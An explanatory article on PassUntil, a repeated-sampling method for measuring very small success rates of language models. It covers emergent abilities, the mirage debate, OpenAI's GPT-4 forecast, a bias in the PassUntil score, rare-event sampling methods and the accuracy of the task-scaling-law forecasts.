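# PassUntil: predicting emergent abilities of language models from very small success rates

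## Why sudden abilities are hard to predict

PassUntil measures how often a language model solves a problem that it almost never solves. The model answers the same question repeatedly until an answer passes, so a success rate near 1 in 100,000 becomes measurable where an ordinary test would give a score of zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University released the method in an October 2023 preprint, *Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities*, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 as *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They claim that small models improve steadily with size at tasks they appear unable to do, and that this improvement is regular enough to forecast the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model from those of smaller ones. They also found tasks on which improvement accelerates with size in a way that their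 law for predicting scores does not allow.

### Loss, and what it leaves out

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because this process, called sampling, is random, the same model can get the same question right once and wrong the next time. The success rate is the probability that one sampled answer passes the test for the question.

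Model size, N, is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts to lower the loss. The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.37 for the correct token, and a loss of 0.5 to about 0.61.

Loss falls with size in a remarkably regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it follows a power law in model size, in the amount of training data and in training compute, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. For model size, Hu and colleagues start from this form:

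L = cN^(-α) + L0

L0 is the floor, the loss that would remain however large the model grew, because nobody can always know the next word of a text. The other term is the excess over that floor. The constant c sets its size, and the exponent α sets how quickly extra parameters shrink it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives Kaplan's exponent for model size as about 0.076. At that value, doubling N cuts the excess by about 5%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 16%. Kaplan's own formula, which *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) reproduces, has no floor term; later researchers added one. The law is an observed regularity, and its slope differs between experimental regimes, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

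Even when a model's loss is known, it is hard to predict how many problems the model will solve. Loss averages over all the tokens in a body of text, most of which have no bearing on any particular task. A model can lower its loss by learning football results without getting better at adding three-digit numbers. Even the loss on a task's own answers does not determine the success rate. For example, on two questions with one-token answers, a model that gives the right token a probability of 0.5 both times has an average success rate of 0.5. A model that gives it 0.9 on one question and 0.278 on the other has the same loss but an average success rate of 0.59.

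In real models, too, loss is only loosely related to performance on downstream tasks. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite an experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity (the exponential of the loss) but differed dramatically on such tasks. On multiple-choice tests, the score also depends on how much probability the model puts on the wrong options, not just the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the unpredictability of these tests to that dependence.

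### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard definition of an emergent ability. Such an ability is absent in small models and present in larger ones, so extrapolating the small models' scores would not have predicted it. On a plot of score against scale, performance stays close to random guessing up to some threshold and then climbs well above it.

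The first example is arithmetic, specifically adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. The tasks come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that many researchers contributed. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then accuracy jumped with the 13-billion-parameter model, which took about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations to train. Accuracy for Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion parameters and 10^23 operations. For three-digit addition alone, Berti and colleagues quote accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

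These last figures look less strange as ratios. The score rose eightfold when model size roughly doubled, then tenfold when size grew thirteenfold. How surprising the jump seems depends partly on whether gains are measured as ratios or differences, and partly on whether the low scores are accurate enough to extrapolate from.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved among small LaMDA models even though their scores were no better than chance. But the loss curves did not indicate the model size at which scores would jump.

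### The mirage argument

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (April 2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the sudden jumps in ability come from the researcher's choice of measurement. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023. They make two points, and Hu and colleagues accept only one of them.

The main point concerns all-or-nothing metrics. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of an exact match is p^10. (Independence is false in practice, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge; they use it as an approximation.) Let p rise in even steps from one model to the next:

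| Probability that a token is correct | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Exact-match rate | Chance that a 100-question test scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.006 | 55% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.028 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.107 | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.349 | practically nil |

The number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line while the exact-match rate rises from about 0.001 to 0.35, mostly at the end, so the late rise does not reflect a sudden change in the model.

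Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they rescored the same outputs using token edit distance instead of accuracy, the sharp curves became smooth. Token edit distance is the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. They also checked the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand on BIG-Bench and found that more than 92% appeared under two metrics: exact string match, and a multiple-choice grade that awards 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Finally, they produced jumps deliberately in small image networks. In one case they counted an image as reconstructed only if the error fell below a cutoff, and a smoothly improving network appeared to acquire the ability all at once.

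Their secondary point is that small tests measure low success rates poorly. With one answer to each of 100 questions, the smallest score above zero is 1%. This smallest detectable difference is the test's resolution. If the true success rate is 0.001, the chance of no correct answers is 0.999^100, or about 90%. Otherwise, the score is at least 1%, which is at least ten times the true rate. The success rates of the first two models in the table differ sixfold, but a test of this size would give both models zero about half the time. At a success rate of 0.001, a 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires about 3,000 answers.

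Schaeffer and colleagues kept accuracy as the metric but generated more questions for the two arithmetic tasks. They found that every model they tested in the GPT-3 family performed above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as expected from the p^10 formula.

### Whether partial credit is an answer

In his 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei replied to the sceptics that for many tasks, people want exact success. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than -2.591, but partial credit for closeness does little to test whether a model can add, and any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary. Berti and colleagues give a stronger example against token edit distance, in which a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724, getting only one token wrong but missing the sum by 7,000.

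Wei conceded that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it let researchers predict a larger model's exact-match score. He had seen no substantial evidence that one could, and he regarded the question as open. In some tasks the substitute is not smooth either. For example, the loss has a large kink on transliteration from the phonetic alphabet.

This argument seems right about forecasting. A smooth curve for one quantity is of limited use unless people can reliably convert it into the quantity they need. But the argument does not support the stronger claim that the model itself changes abruptly, on which later evidence is mixed. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, a squared error on the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng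 and colleagues, 2024) studied abilities against pre-training loss instead of model size and, according to a survey by Berti and colleagues, still found jumps under the Brier score on two exam-style benchmarks. According to the same survey, Sun and Wang (2025) re-examined several thousand publicly ranked models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

One experiment in the survey suggests that both sides could be seeing something real. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on synthetic tasks such as counting, varying only the random seed. Near the critical size, the runs split into one group that failed and another that succeeded. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size, but a curve through one run at each size could show a leap. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities look like products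 of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities.

Hu and colleagues reject the change of metric, so an answer still has to pass outright, but they adopt the higher resolution. Schaeffer and colleagues achieved it by adding questions, which is easy in arithmetic because a program can write them. Hu and colleagues instead sample more answers to the questions already in the test. This also works for programming problems, which are laborious to write, and it still forecasts the quantity Wei cares about.

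### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

There was a precedent. In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included a forecast of how well GPT-4 would write code, which the company had registered before training finished. The test was HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. OpenAI fitted this relationship to smaller models and extended it:

-E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α · C^(-k)

C is training compute, pass_rate(C) is a model's success rate on a problem when trained with that much compute, and α and k are positive constants. E_P is an average over P, a subset of the problems. The negative logarithm of the success rate, averaged over the problems in P, should fall as a power of compute. The α here is a multiplier, unlike the exponent α in the loss scaling law.

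The smaller models used far less compute than GPT-4, but OpenAI describes the gap inconsistently. According to the abstract, they used no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The passage on coding uses the phrase "at most 1,000× less", which literally means at least a thousandth. The abstract's version is probably the intended one, because the introduction to the forecasts gives a range of 1,000 to 10,000 times less. OpenAI separately forecast GPT-4's loss on its internal code, using models with up to 10,000 times less compute and a power law that levels off at a minimum loss.

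The choice of problems matters more, because the test largely leaves out problems that the small models could hardly ever solve, where an emergent ability would appear. OpenAI found very low success rates "difficult or impossible to estimate", so it kept only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once within a large sampling budget. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on the smaller models' results. The published plot covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI describes the forecasts for the other five groups as almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

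Outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 because OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. The plot shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the account of the forecast gives neither the fitted constants nor the sampling budget. Hu and colleagues present their own forecast as the first systematic attempt to verify the kind of predictable scaling that OpenAI had reported.

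The two groups use similar formulas, but they can average in a different order. OpenAI averages the logarithms of the success rates. The simpler of the two kinds of fit that Hu and colleagues use, the dataset-level fit, averages the success rates over all questions and then takes the logarithm. Suppose a model solves one problem at a rate of 0.5 and another at 0.001, and a larger model raises the second rate to 0.01. The average success rate rises only from 0.2505 to 0.255, and its negative logarithm falls from 1.38 to 1.37. The average of the negative logarithms falls from 3.80 to 2.65. OpenAI's measure is therefore much more sensitive to progress on hard problems, but it becomes infinite if the measured success rate on any problem is zero.

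## How PassUntil measures very small success rates

Sampling the same number of answers to every question works poorly, because a hundred answers are more than enough for a question the model gets right half the time but far too few for one it gets right once in 50,000. Before designing their method, Hu and colleagues ran a pilot on two BIG-Bench tasks to see whether small models could ever solve the questions they appear to fail. In Emoji Movie, the model names a film from a row of emojis, and in Date Understanding, it works out a date from a short description. The table shows how many questions each of four small open models got right at least once in 1, 100 or 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

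| Model | Emoji Movie (41 questions): 1 answer | 100 | 10,000 | Date Understanding (50 questions): 1 answer | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0 | 2 | 31 | 0 | 8 | 42 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 7 | 38 | 2 | 18 | 46 |
| OPT-350M | 0 | 4 | 33 | 0 | 4 | 37 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0 | 12 | 39 | 1 | 12 | 46 |

With one answer per question, all four models scored zero on Emoji Movie. With 100 answers, the larger model in each family solved at least three times as many questions as the smaller one. With 10,000, the gap narrowed because both models solved most of the questions. A question counts as solved if just one of the 10,000 answers is correct, so these counts are not accuracies. A model with a success rate of only about 1 in 14,000 on a question has an even chance of solving it this way.

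### The procedure

PassUntil lets the number of answers vary with the difficulty of the question:

1. Draw one random answer from the model.
2. Check it immediately. For HumanEval, the checker runs the problem's unit tests on the program; for the other tasks, it looks for the right text in the output.
3. Repeat until r answers have passed or the number of answers reaches a cap.
4. Report the PassUntil score, r/K, where K is the number of answers drawn.

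Hu and colleagues set r, the number of passing answers needed to stop sampling, to 1 or 2 to save computation. They sampled at most 10,000 answers per question for HumanEval and 100,000 for the other tasks. If r is 2 and the first two answers to pass are the 300th and the 1,000th, the question's score is 2/1,000, or 0.002. The model's score on the whole test is the average over all the questions.

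PassUntil samples answers because the probability a language model assigns to the reference answer is not the success rate. A programming problem has many correct solutions besides the reference. Even a single correct string can be split into tokens in several ways. With GPT-4's tokenizer, a model can produce "123" as one token, as "12" followed by "3", or as three separate digits, and each version has its own probability. In Emoji Movie, the model also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the probability of the right title is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it.

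This argument is weaker for tasks with one short answer and no reasoning, such as rewriting a date in another format. For these tasks, a single pass through the model gives the probability of the reference tokens, which is a lower bound on the success rate and has no sampling noise.

### A bias in the score

The October 2023 preprint includes a proof that the score is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages to the true success rate, p. The proof does not apply to r/K, the score an evaluator computes from a run. K, the number of answers needed to get r passes, has an expected value of r/p, so r divided by that expected value is exactly p. But the average of r/K is higher than r divided by the average K. For example, if two runs with r = 1 take 10 and 190 answers, the average K is 100, which gives 0.01. The two runs' scores are 0.1 and about 0.005, which average about 0.053.

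The ICLR version claims only that r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of p that makes the observed K most probable. That is true, but a maximum-likelihood estimate can still have a large bias. With r = 1, the first pass comes on answer k with probability p(1-p)^(k-1) and produces a score of 1/k. Summing over all k gives the expected score:

E[1/K] = -p ln(p) / (1-p)

A similar sum gives the expected score for r = 2. The table shows how many times too high the score is on average, ignoring the cap:

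| True success rate | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 2.0 |

The excess comes from lucky early passes. At a success rate of 0.01, the first answer passes 1% of the time and earns a score of 1. Those runs alone contribute 0.01 to the average, which equals the true rate, and runs that pass later push the average above it. Using more questions does not remove the bias, because the average over questions settles on the inflated value. The bias also distorts comparisons between models. With r = 1, a thousandfold improvement from 0.00001 to 0.01 would look like an improvement of about 400 times. With r = 2, the inflation is nearly constant at low success rates, so ratios between models stay nearly accurate.

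For r of at least 2, there is a simple correction: report (r-1)/(K-1) instead. Sampling always stops on a pass, so the last answer is a pass by construction, and the correction leaves it out. The negative binomial distribution, which describes K, shows that the result is exactly unbiased. The probability that pass number r comes on answer k is

C(k-1, r-1) p^r (1-p)^(k-r)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. Multiplying by (r-1)/(k-1) turns C(k-1, r-1) into C(k-2, r-2). What remains is p times the probability that pass number r-1 comes on answer k-1. Those probabilities add up to 1 over all k, so the expected score is p.

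With r = 1, the only unbiased score is 1 if the first answer passes and 0 otherwise, which is the same as testing one answer. Removing the bias also doesn't make the score precise. With r = 2 and a success rate of 0.01, the corrected score for a single question has a standard deviation of nearly twice the true rate. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 100 passes.

It is unclear how much of this affects the published results. Hu and colleagues list the success rates of six models on two HumanEval problems, and every value, such as 0.000625 or 0.796875, is a whole multiple of 1/1,600. A single run with r equal to 1 or 2 could not produce 0.796875, because the only possible values of r/K above one half are 2/3 and 1. This suggests that they drew a fixed 1,600 answers to these problems and counted the passes. That method is unbiased, so the inflation would not apply to these values,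 but its resolution is only 1/1,600.

### What "infinite resolution" leaves out

PassUntil's resolution is infinite only if sampling has no limit. At a success rate of 0.00001, a model has a 37% chance of no passes in 100,000 answers and a 90% chance of none in 10,000. Hu and colleagues ran into this problem on three of eight further tasks, where one or both of the two smallest models scored zero even with the higher cap. Their plots can't show a score of zero, because log(-log PU) is infinite when PU is zero.

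A model with success rate p on a question needs about 1/p answers for each pass. If all 41 Emoji Movie questions reach the cap, one model has to write 4.1 million answers. Mostly small models need this many answers, because success rates usually rise with size, but small models take little compute to run.

A few very hard questions can account for most of the attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a procedure equivalent to PassUntil with r = 1 and no cap. It shows that the expected number of attempts per question is infinite if the share of questions still unsolved after k attempts falls more slowly than 1/k. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HumanEval, that share fell roughly as k^(-0.34), so ten times as many attempts would still leave about 46% of the remaining questions unsolved.

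Their remedy is to attempt every unsolved question once per round. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, a small Llama model solved 81% of the questions in the first round. With the same number of attempts, it solved only 34% when it finished each question before starting the next. Rounds would save PassUntil no attempts if every question runs until it passes or reaches the cap, but they would help when the budget runs out early, because no question would be left untried.

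Sampling on this scale also requires an extremely reliable automatic checker. If the checker wrongly passes 1 in 10,000 bad answers, a model with a true success rate of 0.00001 will appear to succeed about eleven times as often as it does.

Lucky guesses cause the same problem even when the checker works as designed. In Emoji Movie, an answer passes if the output contains the film's title, and some titles are common words. Hu and colleagues found that small and large models had similar success rates on these questions, mainly because random text sometimes contained the word. They used a standard language-processing toolkit to identify the common words and removed 9 of the 50 questions. They also removed 3 of the 50 Date Understanding questions because the model could take the answer from the question without reasoning about dates. One of these gives the date of a meeting "tomorrow" and then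 asks for tomorrow's date.

The removals were reasonable, because a few guessable questions can account for most of a low average. One question with a success rate of 0.01 adds 0.00024 to the average of a 41-question test, far more than the other 40 add together if their rates are near 0.00001. Hu and colleagues say they chose which questions to remove by inspecting them, without leaking information about the 2.4-billion-parameter model they were forecasting. But the removals favour a law relating success to model size, since they take out questions on which size makes little difference. The forecasts therefore apply to the tests without those questions.

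PassUntil excludes multiple-choice tests. With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, so PassUntil with r = 1 would stop after about four answers. If a little knowledge raised the success rate from 0.25 to 0.25001, it would take nearly 2 billion answers to make the standard error as small as the improvement. A rise from 0 to 0.00001 would take only about 100,000 answers. This restriction is serious because multiple-choice grading is one of the two metrics behind most reported emergent abilities.

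### Estimating questions that never pass

If a question has no passes in 100,000 answers, its success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.00003. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) estimates how success rates are distributed across the whole test instead of measuring each question separately.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single question with success rate p, pass@k is 1 - (1-p)^k, so the chance that every answer fails shrinks exponentially as k grows. But for the Pythia models, the negative logarithm of the average pass@k over 128 problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, fell only as a power of k, because a few very hard problems remain unsolved long after the others. Under mild conditions, the average provably follows a power law with exponent b only if the density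 of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b-1).

Their estimator models this distribution with a flexible family of curves, such as a scaled beta distribution. It sorts the questions into bins by measured success rate and finds the curve that makes the observed bin counts most probable. Questions with no passes go into a bin that runs from 0 to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. Their individual rates remain unknown, but their count helps determine the curve. An evaluator can then use the curve to predict pass@k for k larger than n.

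On synthetic data with a known exponent, the estimator's relative error was about a tenth of ordinary regression's. Equivalently, it needed 100 to 10,000 times less sampling for the same accuracy. On the MATH problems, where the true exponent is unknown, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the two methods agree closely when both use all the data, but they did not show that the estimator needs less sampling on real questions.

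Some of the same researchers later showed, in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), that the estimator's binning biases the fitted success rates downward, so its pass@k predictions are too low when k is large. They instead fit a beta-binomial distribution directly to each question's passes and attempts. They also send each new attempt to the question with the fewest passes and, if several tie, to the one with the fewest attempts. Every question is therefore solved once before any is solved twice, which amounts to running PassUntil in rounds. On MATH, this combination had the lowest error for nearly every k and sampling budget they tried. They could not check success rates below 0.0001, because they had only 10,000 answers per problem.

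The same fit would work for PassUntil's own data. Its likelihood does not depend on the stopping rule, so stopping on a pass needs no special correction. A question that reaches the cap is entered as 0 passes in 100,000 attempts instead of as a success rate of zero. However, the fit assumes a shape for the distribution, and Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that a beta distribution may not match a real benchmark. The fit would also only slightly improve the estimate of a test's average success rate. Even if half the questions had rates below 0.00001, together they would add less than 0.000005 to the average.

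### Finding rare answers with fewer samples

PassUntil samples answers in the ordinary way until a rare one appears. Several research groups have tried to make rare outputs appear more often and then correct for the change. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling, which draws from an altered distribution that favours the rare outputs and then weights each output to undo the alteration. They studied how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They describe direct sampling, the method PassUntil uses, as the only existing method comparable to theirs for this problem.

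Their technique would be difficult to apply to PassUntil's tasks. It can guide sampling towards harder text because a readability score has many levels. A pass-or-fail test doesn't show which wrong answers are closer to being correct, so an evaluator would first need to replace it with a graded score.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers in parallel and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how promising they look. They copy answers in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased however they form the groups, but its efficiency depends heavily on the grouping. In a test where a small model wrote a toxic story with probability 0.0000124, the best grouping used the model's internal activations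 early in the story and a toxicity score later, and was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient as plain sampling. A twofold gain is modest, since Liu and colleagues estimate that reliably measuring a probability near 0.00001 may take around a million plain samples.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, work with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Their model always outputs its most probable token and only the input is random, so they measure how often a certain token appears across many prompts rather than how often the model solves a given question. They run into the same difficulty with zeros, because searches for inputs that trigger the rarest tokens often find none, and error measures that use the logarithm of the estimate then break down. Parulekar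 and Liu propose a measure that gives a zero estimate a large but finite penalty. When hard questions have too few nonzero scores, Hu and colleagues estimate the success rates from the loss on the reference answer.

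## The task scaling law and the forecast it was tested on

Hu and colleagues used the loss scaling law to derive a formula relating a model's success rate to its size, so that they could forecast a larger model's success rate from those of smaller ones.

### From loss to success rate

The probability that a model writes a particular answer is the product of the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens, one after another. A token with loss L_i has probability exp(-L_i), so the whole answer has probability exp(-(L_1 + L_2 + ...)). Hu and colleagues assume that the loss on each token follows the loss scaling law, with its own constants:

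L_i = c_i N^(-α_i) + L0_i

They then make three simplifications. One sequence of tokens is so much likelier than any other correct answer that its probability is roughly the success rate. The floor L0_i is zero for every token, so a good enough model would be certain of the whole answer. And the loss on every token falls at the same speed, so one exponent α serves for all of them. The constants c_i add up to a single c, which gives the task scaling law:

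PU = exp(-cN^(-α))

Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

log(-log PU) = log c - α log N

Under this law, an ability can seem to appear suddenly. If α is 0.38, doubling the model's size multiplies -log PU by about 0.77. A success rate of 0.00001 then rises fourteenfold, to 0.00014, but the model still scores zero on an ordinary test. The same doubling raises a success rate of 0.5 by about 0.09, which any test of reasonable size can detect.

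None of the assumptions is exactly true. Programming problems have many correct solutions. A law with no floor on the loss implies that every question eventually reaches a success rate of 1, even if it is ambiguous or has a faulty answer key. If tokens improve at different speeds, the line bends. The loss scaling law describes averages over large amounts of text, so the loss on a single token need not follow it. The derivation is therefore a reason to try the formula, but evidence for it has to come from real models.

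### The models

Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They kept the proportions of the network roughly constant and gave each model about 20 training tokens per parameter. They trained the first series only on code, 30% of it Python. For the second, they used a mixture of 65% text from the Pile, a large general collection, and 27% code, with the rest from research papers and the programming forum Stack Overflow. In both series, the final training loss followed the loss scaling law, although the two largest models had a temporary spike in loss during training.

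The researchers fitted the task scaling law to the six smaller models in each series and held out the largest. Because the training data grew in proportion to the parameters, N represents both model size and the amount of training data in these fits. The fitted constants would not apply to a 2.4-billion-parameter model trained on ten times as much text.

### Two ways to fit the law

The dataset-level method fits one line to the models' average success rates. The instance-level method fits a line for each question, extends it to the larger model and averages the predicted success rates. Hu and colleagues introduced the instance-level method because easy questions approach a success rate of 1 while hard ones are still near zero.

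The table gives the success rates on HumanEval problems 20 and 24. Its last row gives the values for the largest model, found by extending a least-squares line for each problem.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Problem 20 | Problem 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03B | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.00375 |
| 0.1B | 0.109 | 2.18 | 0 | 0.05125 |
| 0.2B | 0.241 | 4.82 | 0 | 0.350625 |
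| 0.5B | 0.499 | 9.99 | 0.000625 | 0.3625 |
| 0.9B | 0.892 | 17.9 | 0.001875 | 0.568125 |
| 1.5B | 1.542 | 30.8 | 0.008125 | 0.796875 |
| 2.4B (extrapolated) | 2.45 | 49.0 | about 0.016 | about 0.81 |

For problem 20, only the three nonzero scores are usable. With N in billions, the values of log(-log PU) are 2.00, 1.84 and 1.57, and the line through them has α = 0.38 and c = 5.8. At 2.45 billion parameters, -log PU is 5.8 × 2.45^(-0.38), or about 4.1, so the predicted success rate is about 0.016. The line also gives a success rate of about 0.00005 for the 0.2B model, which is consistent with its score of zero.

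This forecast depends heavily on very few passes. If the model answered 1,600 times, as the scores suggest, its score of 0.000625 comes from a single pass. A second pass by that model would have lowered the forecast from 0.016 to 0.013.

Problem 24 has six usable scores and a much steeper line, with α = 0.80. Its success rate jumps from 0.05 to 0.35 between the second and third models, then barely changes at the next size, so the line fits the scores only roughly.

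These two problems also show why averaging first can mislead. A dataset-level fit to their average success rates gives 0.49 for the largest model, while the instance-level fits average 0.41. With problem 20 at 0.016, an average of 0.49 would require the model to solve problem 24 about 97% of the time. The average rose quickly while problem 24 was improving, and the dataset-level fit extends that rise even though problem 24 has little room left to improve.

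### Filling in the hardest questions

When a question has too few nonzero scores to fit a line, Hu and colleagues use the loss on its reference answer, which they can measure for even the smallest model. They estimate the relationship between loss and success rate from easier questions with both measurements, extrapolate each hard question's loss to the 2.4B model, and convert that loss into a success rate.

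The paper reports the relationship between success rate (PU) and loss as a multiple of the loss. The multiple is 0.22 and 0.23 for HumanEval in the two series, 0.43 for Emoji Movie and 0.96 for Date Understanding. Taken literally, the formula makes success rise with loss, so the multiple probably gives -log PU instead of PU. If the loss is also the total over the reference answer, a multiple of 1 means that the model succeeds about as often as it would write that exact answer. Date Understanding, which has short answers, is close to 1. On HumanEval, a reference solution with a total loss of 20 has a probability of about 2 in a billion, but a multiple of 0.22 gives a success rate of about 0.012. On this reading, the assumption that one answer dominates fits Date Understanding well but not HumanEval.

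The conversion is approximate because questions with the same loss can have different success rates. Hu and colleagues present it as a way to save computation and say they would not need it if they could sample every question until it passed.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The table compares the forecasts with the largest model's measured success rates. A plus sign means that the forecast was too high.

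| Task and series | Measured | Dataset-level fit | Error | Instance-level fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 0.05990 | 0.06550 | +9% | 0.05987 | -0.05% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 0.04279 | 0.05191 | +21% | 0.04402 | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.00346 | 0.00377 | +9% | 0.00352 | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.002608 | 0.002381 | -9% | 0.003112 | +19% |

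These are good forecasts. The 2.4B model would usually score zero on Emoji Movie in an ordinary test with one answer per question, but both fits came within 20% of its true success rate. Fitting each question separately cut the average error from about 12% to 6%.

The 0.05% prediction error in the paper's abstract is the best of four results and is probably partly luck. If the model answered each of the 164 HumanEval problems 1,600 times, random variation alone could give the measured average a standard error of up to 0.8%. The standard error is smaller if the problems differ in difficulty, but even 0.4% would be eight times the reported error, so repeating the measurement would probably have given a larger prediction error.

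On Emoji Movie, the instance-level fit doubled the error. A forecast that was 0.02 too high on one of the 41 questions would account for all the overshoot. The loss on a film's title may also be a poor guide when the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

The forecasts also extrapolate only a short way beyond the fitted models. The held-out model has 1.6 times the parameters of the largest fitted model and took about 2.5 times the compute to train, whereas OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 spanned a roughly thousandfold increase in compute. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test models of 10 billion parameters or more, and they do not claim to predict every task.

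Hu and colleagues promised to release all the model checkpoints, which would let others resample the answers and repeat the fits. The checkpoints do not appear to be on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The paper's page there links to no models or datasets, and none of the 14 models that the Tsinghua NLP group lists on the site belongs to either series.

### Forecasting over longer distances

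A later test used public models and a much larger gap. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, credit the insights of Hu and colleagues and OpenAI's forecast as their motivation. They studied eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at several points in training. Each model attempted 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH many times. They fitted this law:

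-log(pass@k) = E0(k) + C0(k) · C^(-α(k))

C is training compute, and E0, C0 and α are constants that they fit separately for each k. When k is 1, pass@k is the average success rate. The formula is then a dataset-level version of the task scaling law, with compute in place of model size and an added floor, E0.

Schaeffer and colleagues then left the higher-compute models out of the fit and forecast the 12-billion-parameter model's results from the rest. On GSM8K, with k at 1 or 100, the forecasts became reliable once the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With k at 10,000, the fit needed models within a factor of about 30. Fits limited to models with less compute than this had larger errors and unstable constants.

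At k = 1, the error levelled off near 10%, measured in -log(pass@k) rather than in the success rate. At a success rate of 0.06, an error of that size makes the forecast about a quarter too low or a third too high. On the same logarithmic scale, the dataset-level errors of Hu and colleagues are between 1.5% and 6%. The Pythia forecasts are less accurate, but they remain useful when extrapolated much further.

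These results also bear on the assumption of no floor. For GSM8K at k = 1, the fitted floor was about 2, which would limit the success rate to exp(-2), or about 14%, however much compute went into training. The floor disappeared at around k = 100. On the harder MATH problems, the fitted floor was still about 0.45 at k = 10,000, which would leave about 36% of the problems unsolved.

The floor is probably not a fixed property of the test. When Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a second law, with separate terms for parameters and training tokens, the GSM8K floor at k = 1 was 3.87, which implies a limit of about 2%. In theory the two laws should give the same floor, but they don't, so the data do not determine it well. Other small models have far exceeded both limits on GSM8K, so any real limit must come from Pythia and its training. Leaving out the floor may matter little for a forecast at 2.5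 times the compute, but at 1,000 times it could make the difference between a forecast success rate of 10% and one of 90%.

Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted success as a function of the probability that models give to reference solutions, much as the PassUntil forecasts do for hard questions. On GSM8K, the constants of this third law stayed stable even when the fit used only models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. On MATH, they stayed stable only up to a gap of about 100 times. The law's forecasts were no more accurate overall, and using it before training the larger model would also require forecasting that model's probabilities.

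### How often such laws fail

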